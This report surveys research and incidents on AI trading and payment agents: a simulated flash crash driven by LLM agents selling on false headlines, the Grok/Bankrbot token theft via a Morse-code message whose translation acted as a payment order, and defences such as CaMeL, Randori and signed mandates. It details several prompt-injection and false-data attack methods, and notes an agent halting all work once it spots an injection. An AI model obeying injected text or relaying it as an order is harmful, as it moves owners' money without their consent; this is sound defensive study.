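When many agents sell in response to the same false report, each sale lowers the price the next agent gets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market with hundreds of agents modeled on the decisions of three real language models. With 300 or more agents, one false headline crashed the market in every run. Ordinary software that could stop the agents without consulting the model prevented the crashes.

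### What published trading agents leave out

Wang and Saxena first checked 15 academic designs for trading agents against FARSIGHT, their framework of safety features. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, or an agent that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before acting on it.

Seven of the designs have released code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A stop-loss sells a holding once its price falls to a set level, and a position limit caps how much the agent may hold. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent that manages risk, but its code contains neither. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report, and no code acts on it. TradingAgents also takes more than four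 minutes per decision in its fastest setup, so a risk check that waits for the model may come too late in a crash that lasts minutes.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, did most of the code reading, in three separate runs per program. It had seen Wang and Saxena's ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its results. But a simple text search that didn't use the ratings also found that none of the programs can send an order to a broker.

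The missing limits are less alarming because these are research prototypes. Anyone who connects one to a real account has to add limits or rely on the broker's.

### How three models reacted to false reports

Wang and Saxena then tested how three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, manage a single holding. Each model saw each of 108 market snapshots three times. Every snapshot showed a stock's recent prices and the account's holding of 300 shares. Half also contained an unsourced report that the SEC, the US securities regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. The model replied with "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares.

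They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet (2013), with the president's name removed | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
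| Fake Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the invented investigation or the press release, they sold all or nearly all of the holding. Luna usually replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, but it sold every time it saw the press release, perhaps because that looked like an official company statement. The original release had cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

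Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases, so the lower rate apparently came from recall of the event, not an assessment of the claim. A broker that tested a model on famous hoaxes would overestimate its resistance to new ones.

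The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time after a 6% fall if its holding was already losing money. After a fall, Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold, depending on whether its holding was losing money. A model that sells because prices are falling can deepen a crash that something else started.

### A market with one share

The simulated market trades one share, worth $100, for an hour. In each second the price changes by

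$$P_{t+1} - P_t = \lambda_t\big[80\,(100 - P_t) + q_t\big] + \text{noise}.$$

The first term in the brackets represents value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. $q_t$ is the number of shares that everyone else buys in that second, minus the number they sell. The price impact, $\lambda_t$, is how far the price moves per share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile, because real markets have fewer waiting orders at such times.

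If someone sells steadily, the price falls until value traders buy at the same rate. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price has fallen, so the price settles after falling by 200/80 = $2.50.

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the delay that Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents don't all decide at the same moment. The simulation uses the probabilities from the earlier test instead of calling a language model for every decision. When an agent sells, it sells all its shares in one order, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one.

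Wang and Saxena tried three shocks:

1. A false headline about an SEC investigation, which each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of seeing. Without agents, the price falls by 0.1%.
2. A sell program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price falls by 2.6%.
3. A larger sell program, modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash, that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without agents, the price falls by 9.2%.

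They ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% below the share's value as a flash crash.

### From 2% of runs to all of them

With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, the false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The results for Luna and Gemini were within 8 percentage points of these.

The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares in total, which the market could absorb if they were sold slowly. The smaller program sells the same number in ten minutes, and the price falls by only 2.6%. The agents sell within about four minutes, which at a steady rate would lower the price by about 5.8%. The average deepest fall was 9.6%, and the size of the individual orders probably explains much of the difference. When 200 agents split each sale into four smaller orders, the headline caused no crashes, compared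 with crashes in about 90% of runs when they sold all at once. But with 400 agents, every run crashed even with split orders.

The agents are dangerous in this market because their decisions are correlated. If 400 agents each had an independent 5% chance of selling in a given four-minute period, about 20 would sell, and it would be very rare for more than 35 to sell. But if the agents run on DeepSeek or Gemini, a shared headline makes about 370 of them sell together. Of the 15 published designs, 14 read news and 12 used models from the GPT-4 family, so a single report could affect many of them in the same way.

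Making the agents less alike helped only when there were few of them. A mixture of the three models still crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, cut the crash rate at that size to 4%, but every run with 400 agents crashed. Varying the time between decisions from one to ten minutes helped more. Only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, though 97% did with 600.

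The owners of the 400 agents lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings, or about $1,560 each. Someone who had sold borrowed shares before posting the headline could buy them back cheaply during the crash, without breaking into any of the agents.

Some crashes happened without an attacker. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller sell program became a flash crash in 94% of runs, because the agents sold as the price fell and their holdings lost money. With 400 agents, the larger program's price fall was 17.3% instead of 9.2%. When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%.

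### Stopping the agents without asking the model

Wang and Saxena tested three controls:

- **A halt that needs no model call.** Software freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation (three standard deviations).
- **Loss and position limits.** Software prevents an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. It uses the broker's prices, so false text can't affect the calculation.
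- **Confirmation.** An agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
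| Confirmation | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt worked against all three shocks because it responds to the price, regardless of what caused the selling. The limits were slower to stop the headline crash because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

Checking the headline against a second source worked perfectly, largely because the simulation assumed that no other source carried it. When Wang and Saxena let the check fail for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. It crashed in none when the halt and the limits were also in place. The check also can't help when agents react to a real fall in price.

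### Why a stop-loss made the crash worse

The loss limit stops an agent from trading but leaves it holding its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% threshold. The stop-loss caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

Each forced sale lowers the price and pushes other agents past their thresholds, so they have to sell too. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price rule above would lower the price by $48 even in a calm market. The halt couldn't prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The simulation may overstate the size of the collapse, since real buyers might step in before a price halved, but the chain reaction doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

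A halted agent can leave its owner holding overpriced shares. Wang and Saxena tested this with true bad news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held the shares. With the halt and the limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

This test favours halting because the company's value fell once and did not change afterwards. If the value kept falling, the owner of a halted agent would keep losing money until a person sold the shares or allowed the agent to trade again.

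### Why the exchange didn't pause trading

US exchanges already pause trading in a share after a sudden move. In the version that Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The pause didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Because the agents sold over about four minutes, the average fell along with the price. For example, a price that falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes has a five-minute average of $96.80. The boundary is then $91.96, so the price never reaches it.

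With 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger sell program did trigger the pause, on average twice per run. The price still fell by 12.9%, compared with 9.2% without agents.

### The price of false halts

A halt triggered by small falls will sometimes stop agents unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still kept the fall after each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

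Real markets would probably cause more false halts than this simulation. The simulated noise follows a bell curve, but real prices make large jumps more often and can fall sharply on genuine news.

An attacker could also trigger the halt on purpose. Under the price rule, three standard deviations is about 16 cents, so selling about 400 shares, worth $40,000, could freeze every agent in the market for ten minutes. None of the experiments tests this attack. The freeze would stop the agents from panic selling, but it would also block trades their owners wanted.

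### How much the simulation can tell

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how much trading the market can absorb. The simulated share is thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood has reported, but those 1,500 would all have to hold the same share and act on the same report.

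The value traders are also unusually helpful because they always know what the share is worth, never run out of money and ignore the false headline. Real people might sell too, as they did after the Emulex hoax, long before language models could trade. But a real company can deny a false report within minutes, which might stop some agents from selling.

The agents' behaviour comes from only nine answers in each market situation. This small sample matters a great deal for Gemini's reaction to falling prices. When Wang and Saxena resampled the nine answers, the smaller sell program caused a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs with 800 Gemini agents. The sample size matters little for the headline, because DeepSeek and Gemini always sold in response to it.

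In another check of the simulation, Luna made each decision live for ten minutes after the headline, at prices its own agents had moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 with 400, as it had with the measured probabilities. The results are therefore good evidence that correlated selling can cause a crash and that a halt can stop it, but the agent counts shouldn't be applied to a particular share.

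### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5), which dates from November 2010, already requires US brokers to enforce limits outside the programs that place orders. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for a customer or capital limit for the firm. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The rule covers every order sent to an exchange, whether it comes from a person or a program.

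The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced a rule that requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of their risk limits, with few exceptions. A customer's AI agent therefore can't raise its own limit, even if an attacker manipulates it into trying.

The 2012 failure at the US broker Knight Capital involved no AI and no attack, but it shows what can happen when nothing enforces an existing limit. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, on 1 August 2012, old code on one of Knight's eight order servers came back into use by mistake. The code no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

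One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the trading after about one second. Knight relied on employees to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Employees then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too.

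Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, reports in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that some brokers still fail to set their own financial thresholds and let a trading venue set them instead.

Wang and Saxena argue that the 15 published designs fall below the standard that applies to ordinary trading programs. This is slightly unfair to the designers, because that standard is a rule for brokers, and an agent that trades through a US broker would be subject to the broker's limits. But those limits wouldn't necessarily prevent the simulated crash, because each agent sells $30,000 of shares that its owner already has, which looks like an ordinary order. To prevent the crash, a broker would need a control that reacts to the combined orders of its customers' agents, or to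 the falling price.

### European rules for trading programs

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets more detailed requirements for investment firms that use trading programs. Several would address Knight's failures directly. A firm must count each order against its limits as soon as it sends the order, whereas Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

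Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets authority, considers this essential when an algorithm misbehaves. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm still needs a limit on how much it can trade before someone cancels its orders.

### A limit on the loss

These controls can give a bound on losses that doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong:

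$$L \le E \times m + S$$

$L$ is the loss up to the moment the halt takes effect. $E$ is the exposure cap, the largest position the software allows, and $m$ is the largest percentage by which the price can move against that position before the halt. $S$ is the most the owner can lose on orders the software has already sent and can't recall.

Suppose an agent may hold at most $30,000 of shares, the price can fall by 4% before trading stops, and a further $6,000 order is already pending. If that order can also lose 4%, the maximum loss is $1,200 + $240 = $1,440, whether the agent makes an ordinary mistake or an attacker feeds it the false headline that causes the largest loss.

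Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At the same rate, an enforced $2 million cap on those positions would have limited the loss to about $140,000, plus the loss on orders already sent. If orders had kept flowing at the average rate, each second of delay would have added about $170,000 to the loss.

The bound holds only if the software enforces the cap on every order, including outstanding ones, and neither the model nor an attacker can change the cap. The halt also has to work, and the estimate of $m$ has to be high enough. A price can jump from $100 to $80 without trading in between, in which case a 4% estimate would be far too low. Shares bought with the owner's own money can't lose more than 100% of their value, but losses from selling borrowed shares have no limit, because the price can keep rising. The bound also excludes losses from holding the position after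 the halt.

The formula also assumes that the agent holds one position until the halt. If the agent buys and sells repeatedly, it can lose money each time without exceeding the cap. A hundred trades of $30,000 that each lose 0.1% would lose $3,000 in total. The software therefore also needs to limit the total loss or the number of trades, as the 3% loss limit and the European rule on repeated executions do.

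Options make it harder to measure exposure. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put option, which obliges it to buy a share at $100 if the option's owner wants to sell. It also buys a put that lets it sell the share at $95. The agent collects $1 per share for the pair and can lose at most $400 on a contract for 100 shares. If a false report leads it to leave out the second put, it can lose up to $9,900. A limit on the price paid for options wouldn't detect the change, so the software has to calculate the whole position's largest possible loss before it allows the order.

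When many agents trade together, $m$ depends on all of them. The 400 simulated agents held $12 million of shares. Multiplying this by the average deepest fall gives about $1.15 million without controls and about $130,000 with the halt. Every agent had the same maximum holding in both cases, so a cap on each account doesn't protect its owner from other people's agents. A broker can, however, reduce $m$ for everyone by halting all the agents together.

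For a payment to a thief, $m$ is usually 100%, because the money is gone as soon as the payment is final. The bound then depends only on how much the agent can send before the software stops it.

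## Payment agents: the Grok wallet theft and designs that separate data from commands

On 4 May 2026, an AI agent called Bankrbot sent 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens to a stranger after Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted a public reply that read like a payment order. No limit on the wallet stopped the payment, and recovering the tokens depended on the stranger's cooperation.

Bankrbot, which belongs to a service called Bankr, trades or transfers cryptocurrency for people who write to it in ordinary language on the social network X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and anyone who controls the account controls the wallet. Grok answers questions on X from its own account, so it had a wallet too, although nobody at xAI managed the wallet.

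### How a translation became a payment

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership token, which reportedly gave the wallet wider permissions.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok published a translation, which was a plain-English instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens.
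4. Bankrbot treated this reply as an order from the wallet's owner and carried it out.

Grok did what the attacker had openly asked it to do, which was to translate. The mistake that lost the money came in the last step, when Bankrbot acted on Grok's reply. The reply did come from Grok's account, but Grok will post many things that strangers ask it to post, so a reply from its account is poor evidence that anyone responsible for the wallet wants to make a payment.

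The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) reports that Grok had already issued 17 tokens through Bankr in March 2025, one of which reached a market value of $30 million, and that Bankr's developers cut off its access. A Bankr developer who posts as 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The team lost that block when it rewrote the agent. It has since added a stronger one, and account owners can now switch off payments triggered by replies on X.

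### What the blockchain shows

The public transaction record on the Base blockchain shows that 3 billion units of a token called DRB left the wallet for another address, and Bankrbot's own post gives the same amount and recipient. The record can't show why Bankrbot made the payment. The Morse code and Grok's part in the theft are well reported, and Bankr confirms that Grok issued the instruction. But the exact wording of the attack is uncertain, because the attacker's message is gone and CryptoSlate had to rely on other people's posts about it.

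Accounts also differ on how Grok's wallet got the membership token. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it to unlock transfers, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, writes that the token let the wallet bypass the standard transfer limits. The security firm SlowMist also blamed permissions that came automatically with membership, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. If the attacker did send the token, anyone could have lifted the wallet's limits by sending it one. The blockchain should show who sent the token and when, which could settle the disagreement.

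Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. SlowMist estimates $174,570. All the accounts agree on the number of tokens, so the estimates must be based on different prices, from about 0.005 to 0.0067 cents per token. The price moved when the attacker sold, which probably explains much of the range. A sale that large also usually brings in less than the quoted price suggests, so the thief may have received less than any of these figures.

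Bankr said that 80% of the funds came back. SlowMist put the share at 80–88%, which would leave the attacker with $21,000 to $35,000, and described the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders called it theft and told BeInCrypto that the attacker did not offer to return the money until the community had identified them.

### Instructions planted on web pages

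An attacker can also plant instructions on a web page and wait for an agent to read them. Researchers at Google looked for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the text they flagged was harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the rest was a mixture of pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve search rankings, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A few of these tried to steal data, but Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

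This is only mildly reassuring for payment agents. The study left out social media, where the attack on Grok took place, and an attacker who wants money needs only one page to reach an agent that can make payments. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that prompt injection isn't a technical problem you solve and move on from.

### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

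Most defences try to make a model better at recognising injected instructions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It has four parts:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program. It never sees the contents of any file, email or web page.
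2. A reading model extracts facts from untrusted text, such as a date or a total. It has no tools, so it can't send money or messages.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source, and anything computed from that value inherits the label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that somebody has written for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter refuses it.

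Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Northwind Paper's March invoice. The planning model might write this program:

```
invoice = read_file("northwind-march.pdf")
amount  = extract(invoice, "total due")
payee   = address_book("Northwind Paper")
send_money(payee, amount)
```

The policy for `send_money` might require the payee to come from the user's request or address book, but accept an amount under $1,000 from a document, such as the invoice's $480.

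An attacker who gets into the supplier's email could add a hidden instruction to the invoice to send the user's savings elsewhere. The attack fails because the planning model never reads the invoice. The reading model does, and the instruction may corrupt its output, but the program accepts only a number from that model and contains only one payment.

The attacker could instead change the bank details on the invoice, a common trick against human bookkeepers. The change would have no effect here because this program doesn't take the account number from the invoice. If the planning model had written a program that did, the interpreter would have labelled the number as untrusted and blocked the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL can block.

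With a correct interpreter and a trustworthy address book, the protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. If $u$ is the user's request, and $d$ and $d'$ are any two versions of the invoice for which the payment goes through, then

$$\text{payee}(u, d) = \text{payee}(u, d').$$

Like a certificate for a fraud model, this covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't cover the amount. If the attacker changes the total from $480 to $980, the interpreter traces the figure to the invoice, which is where the user wanted it to come from, so the agent overpays Northwind by $500.

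### Results on banking tasks

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the usual benchmark for these defences. It gives an agent simulated tools and ordinary tasks, and plants attacks in the data the tools return. Its banking section has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacks, which make 144 combinations.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each banking job, with its policies on and off. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built on similar principles.

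| Agent | Model | Jobs completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

Turning the policies on stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of jobs CaMeL completed by almost half. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points because there are only 16 jobs, but the drop was similar for both models. Some of the attack runs with CaMeL didn't finish, so its totals are lower.

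Strict policies hurt banking tasks so much because many of them need information from outside. *AutoDojo* classes only four of the 16 as fully specified. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants text from the file to influence a payment, which a strict policy is meant to prevent. The loss may be smaller elsewhere. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a completion rate of 67% under strict policies for AgentDojo as a whole.

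Most of the protection came from writing the program before reading any outside text. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs an action an ordinary program for the job would never contain. A program that summarises last month's spending, for example, does not need to call the payment tool. The policies matter mainly in the other 47, where the job already involves an action the attacker could misuse.

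Two of the attacks that got past CaMeL when it ran without policies were among the 97 that were supposed to be safe. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the planning model wrote a program that read the file and called whichever tool each line specified. CaMeL was working as designed, but the program let the untrusted text determine the agent's actions.

The benchmark is also a weak test, because current models already resist its standard attacks. In *The Same Zero* (2026), an undefended agent running DeepSeek's chat model let through 4.3% of 576 banking attacks. One of AgentDojo's own defences, a filter that limits which tools the agent can use, stopped them all but cut the share of jobs the agent completed from 87% to 25%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successful attacks against undefended Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but with only 20 runs each, the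 true rate could be as high as 15% by the rule of three. In the same test, a strict list of approved payees cut completed jobs from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

Nobody had adapted these attacks to the models, so the low rates are weak evidence of safety and make it hard to measure how much protection CaMeL adds. The best argument for CaMeL is its design rather than its score, because the design limits what any injected text can do.

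An attack can also disrupt a payment agent without stealing anything. In the *aiAuthZ* test, Fable 5 completed every job when it wasn't attacked and none when it was. If the model stops work whenever it notices an injection, anyone who can put suspicious text in an invoice can delay the payment.

### Randori and other successors

Garby and colleagues designed Randori to recover the jobs that strict policies block. Its planning model can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use, which they call an endorsement. For the invoice, the program could endorse only the total. The model has to write its endorsements before the agent reads any outside text, so an attacker can't use that text to add one, and a reviewer can see exactly where the program relaxes the rules. Without endorsements, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%.

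In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish the genuine request from the false one because both come from the same file. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. An agent could block the attack by refusing to make any payment based on a file, but then it couldn't do what the user asked.

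Garby and colleagues also wrote computer-checked proofs that Randori's interpreter tracks labels correctly. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always do so. It labels a variable as secret if the program changes it because of a secret, such as whether an account balance is above $10,000. But leaving the variable unchanged can also reveal the secret, and CaMeL doesn't label the variable in that case.

A second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. An attacker who could get the agent to retry 20 times could work out a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar. These leaks don't move money by themselves, but an attacker could use a balance to choose whom to rob.

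Other successors face a similar trade-off between security and usefulness. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which checks an agent's program against security policies before running it. On AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on.

### False data that looks trustworthy

An attacker who can't give the agent commands can still give it false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested false data that a model mistakes for information from a trusted source. For example, an attacker can write an email so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate message from someone the user knows. This resembles the information injection that misled trading agents, but here the attacker also disguises the information's source.

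They added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo, nine of them in banking, and tested them on agents using GPT-5.2. An agent with no extra defences followed 0.2% of ordinary injected instructions but acted on 49% of the false data.

| Defence | Successful false-data attacks | Jobs completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
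| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Outside strict mode, CaMeL let through 25.0% of the attacks when it had no policies and 23.1% with its normal ones. The policies made so little difference because a bug removed the "untrusted" label from values that the reading model extracted from a tool's output, so the policy check passed them. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many jobs as an undefended one.

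The random codes work because the attacker can't guess them, so the model can recognise a forged sender or account number. They fail when the agent uses a whole list. For example, if someone adds a false transaction to an account's history and the user asks for the total, the agent includes it in the sum.

A second model that checks the agent's actions didn't help much either. The checker that Choi and colleagues tested flagged 14 of the 108 attacks, and only one of those for the right reason. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with incorrect information, so the checker had little to flag.

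### When one agent gives orders to another

Many systems divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One agent coordinated the others, one read a database and one sent messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside address.

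The first two agents behaved correctly because their planning models never received the planted text. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as the user's instruction, so its planning model followed the planted text as a trusted order and sent the applicants' details to the outsider.

Something similar happened between Grok and Bankrbot, though neither is known to use CaMeL. The attacker's words reached Bankrbot as a message from the account that controlled the wallet. If Bankrbot had been running CaMeL, its planning model would probably have treated Grok's reply as the user's request and written a program to send the tokens. Tallam and Miller list CaMeL's trust in the first message as one of its gaps. A policy on recipients could still have stopped the payment.

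Peters-Gill and colleagues solve the problem within their own system by giving each message between agents two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter does not run any program that puts anything from a tool's output into the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0% with the new protocol.

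On a set of industrial maintenance jobs, CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the new protocol cut it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If this trend continues, the design will reduce completion rates less as models improve.

The protocol requires every agent in the chain to track where text came from, but a public post on X carries no such record. Bankrbot could detect that Grok had written the reply, but not that Grok was translating a stranger's message.

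### Signed payment mandates

A shop or bank that receives an order from an agent also needs to know that the customer authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the authorisation in digitally signed documents called mandates. A signature depends on the exact contents of the document, so it no longer matches if anyone later changes the price or the payee.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes three kinds of mandate. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants, a Cart Mandate records the details of the purchase, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The user doesn't have to be present when the agent buys something, because the signed mandates show what the user agreed to.

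Suppose a user asks an agent for wireless headphones under $150. A suitable pair costs $90, but a shop falsely claims on its product page that the manufacturer has recalled that pair. Acting on this claim, the agent buys the shop's own pair for $145. Every signature is valid and nobody has altered anything. The purchase matches the signed request, so the user would find it hard to dispute.

A merchant or attacker can therefore still influence everything the agent reads before it decides on a purchase. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2 of AP2 and found 11 places where an attacker might interfere. Among other things, the signatures don't protect messages from other agents or the output of tools. Aviv concludes that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The title of another study of AP2, *Signing the Transaction but Not the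 Decision* (2026), describes the same gap.

Researchers had already found prompt-injection and replay attacks on version 0.1. In a replay attack, someone reuses a genuine authorisation to make a payment the user didn't intend. According to Aviv, version 0.2 fixes some of these problems but adds features that need fresh analysis.

CaMeL limits how outside text can affect the agent's choices, and a mandate stops people from changing the order after the agent has made those choices. Even with both, the shop's false claim about the headphones might still affect what the agent buys, because the user wanted the agent to read product pages and act on them.

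Signatures would have protected Grok's wallet only if a person had to provide them. A signature that Grok's account produced automatically would have shown Bankr that the order came from Grok, which was never in doubt.

### Wrong amounts and bad policies

The attacker who raised Northwind's invoice by $500 gains nothing unless they can get the money out of Northwind's account. Northwind itself could overcharge by $500 every month and collect an extra $6,000 a year without breaking the agent's policy. The $1,000 limit caps the damage from each invoice but doesn't ensure that the total is correct.

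Bookkeepers already check for this by comparing the invoice with the original purchase order, and an agent's policy could require the same check. The order has to come from the company's own records, because an attacker who can edit an emailed invoice can probably edit a purchase order attached to the same email. The check works for goods with an agreed price, but less well for a plumber's or hospital's bill, where nobody knows the total in advance.

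The interpreter also enforces a policy even if the policy is flawed. A rule that payees must be in the address book gives no protection if the agent can add contacts from incoming email, because an attacker can get onto the list first and ask for money later. The tool that adds payees therefore needs as strict a policy as the tool that sends payments. If the reports about Bankr's membership token are right, its rule had a similar flaw, because the software correctly checked that the wallet held the token, but a wallet could hold it without the owner wanting larger transfers.

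Mistakes like these become more likely with more tools, since each tool needs its own policy. Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of tools could have inconsistent and duplicated rules. They suggest sorting actions by risk, so that an agent could look up a calendar entry after a basic check but would need full checks and a person's approval to make a wire transfer. Asking for approval only for risky actions also makes people less likely to click "yes" without reading.

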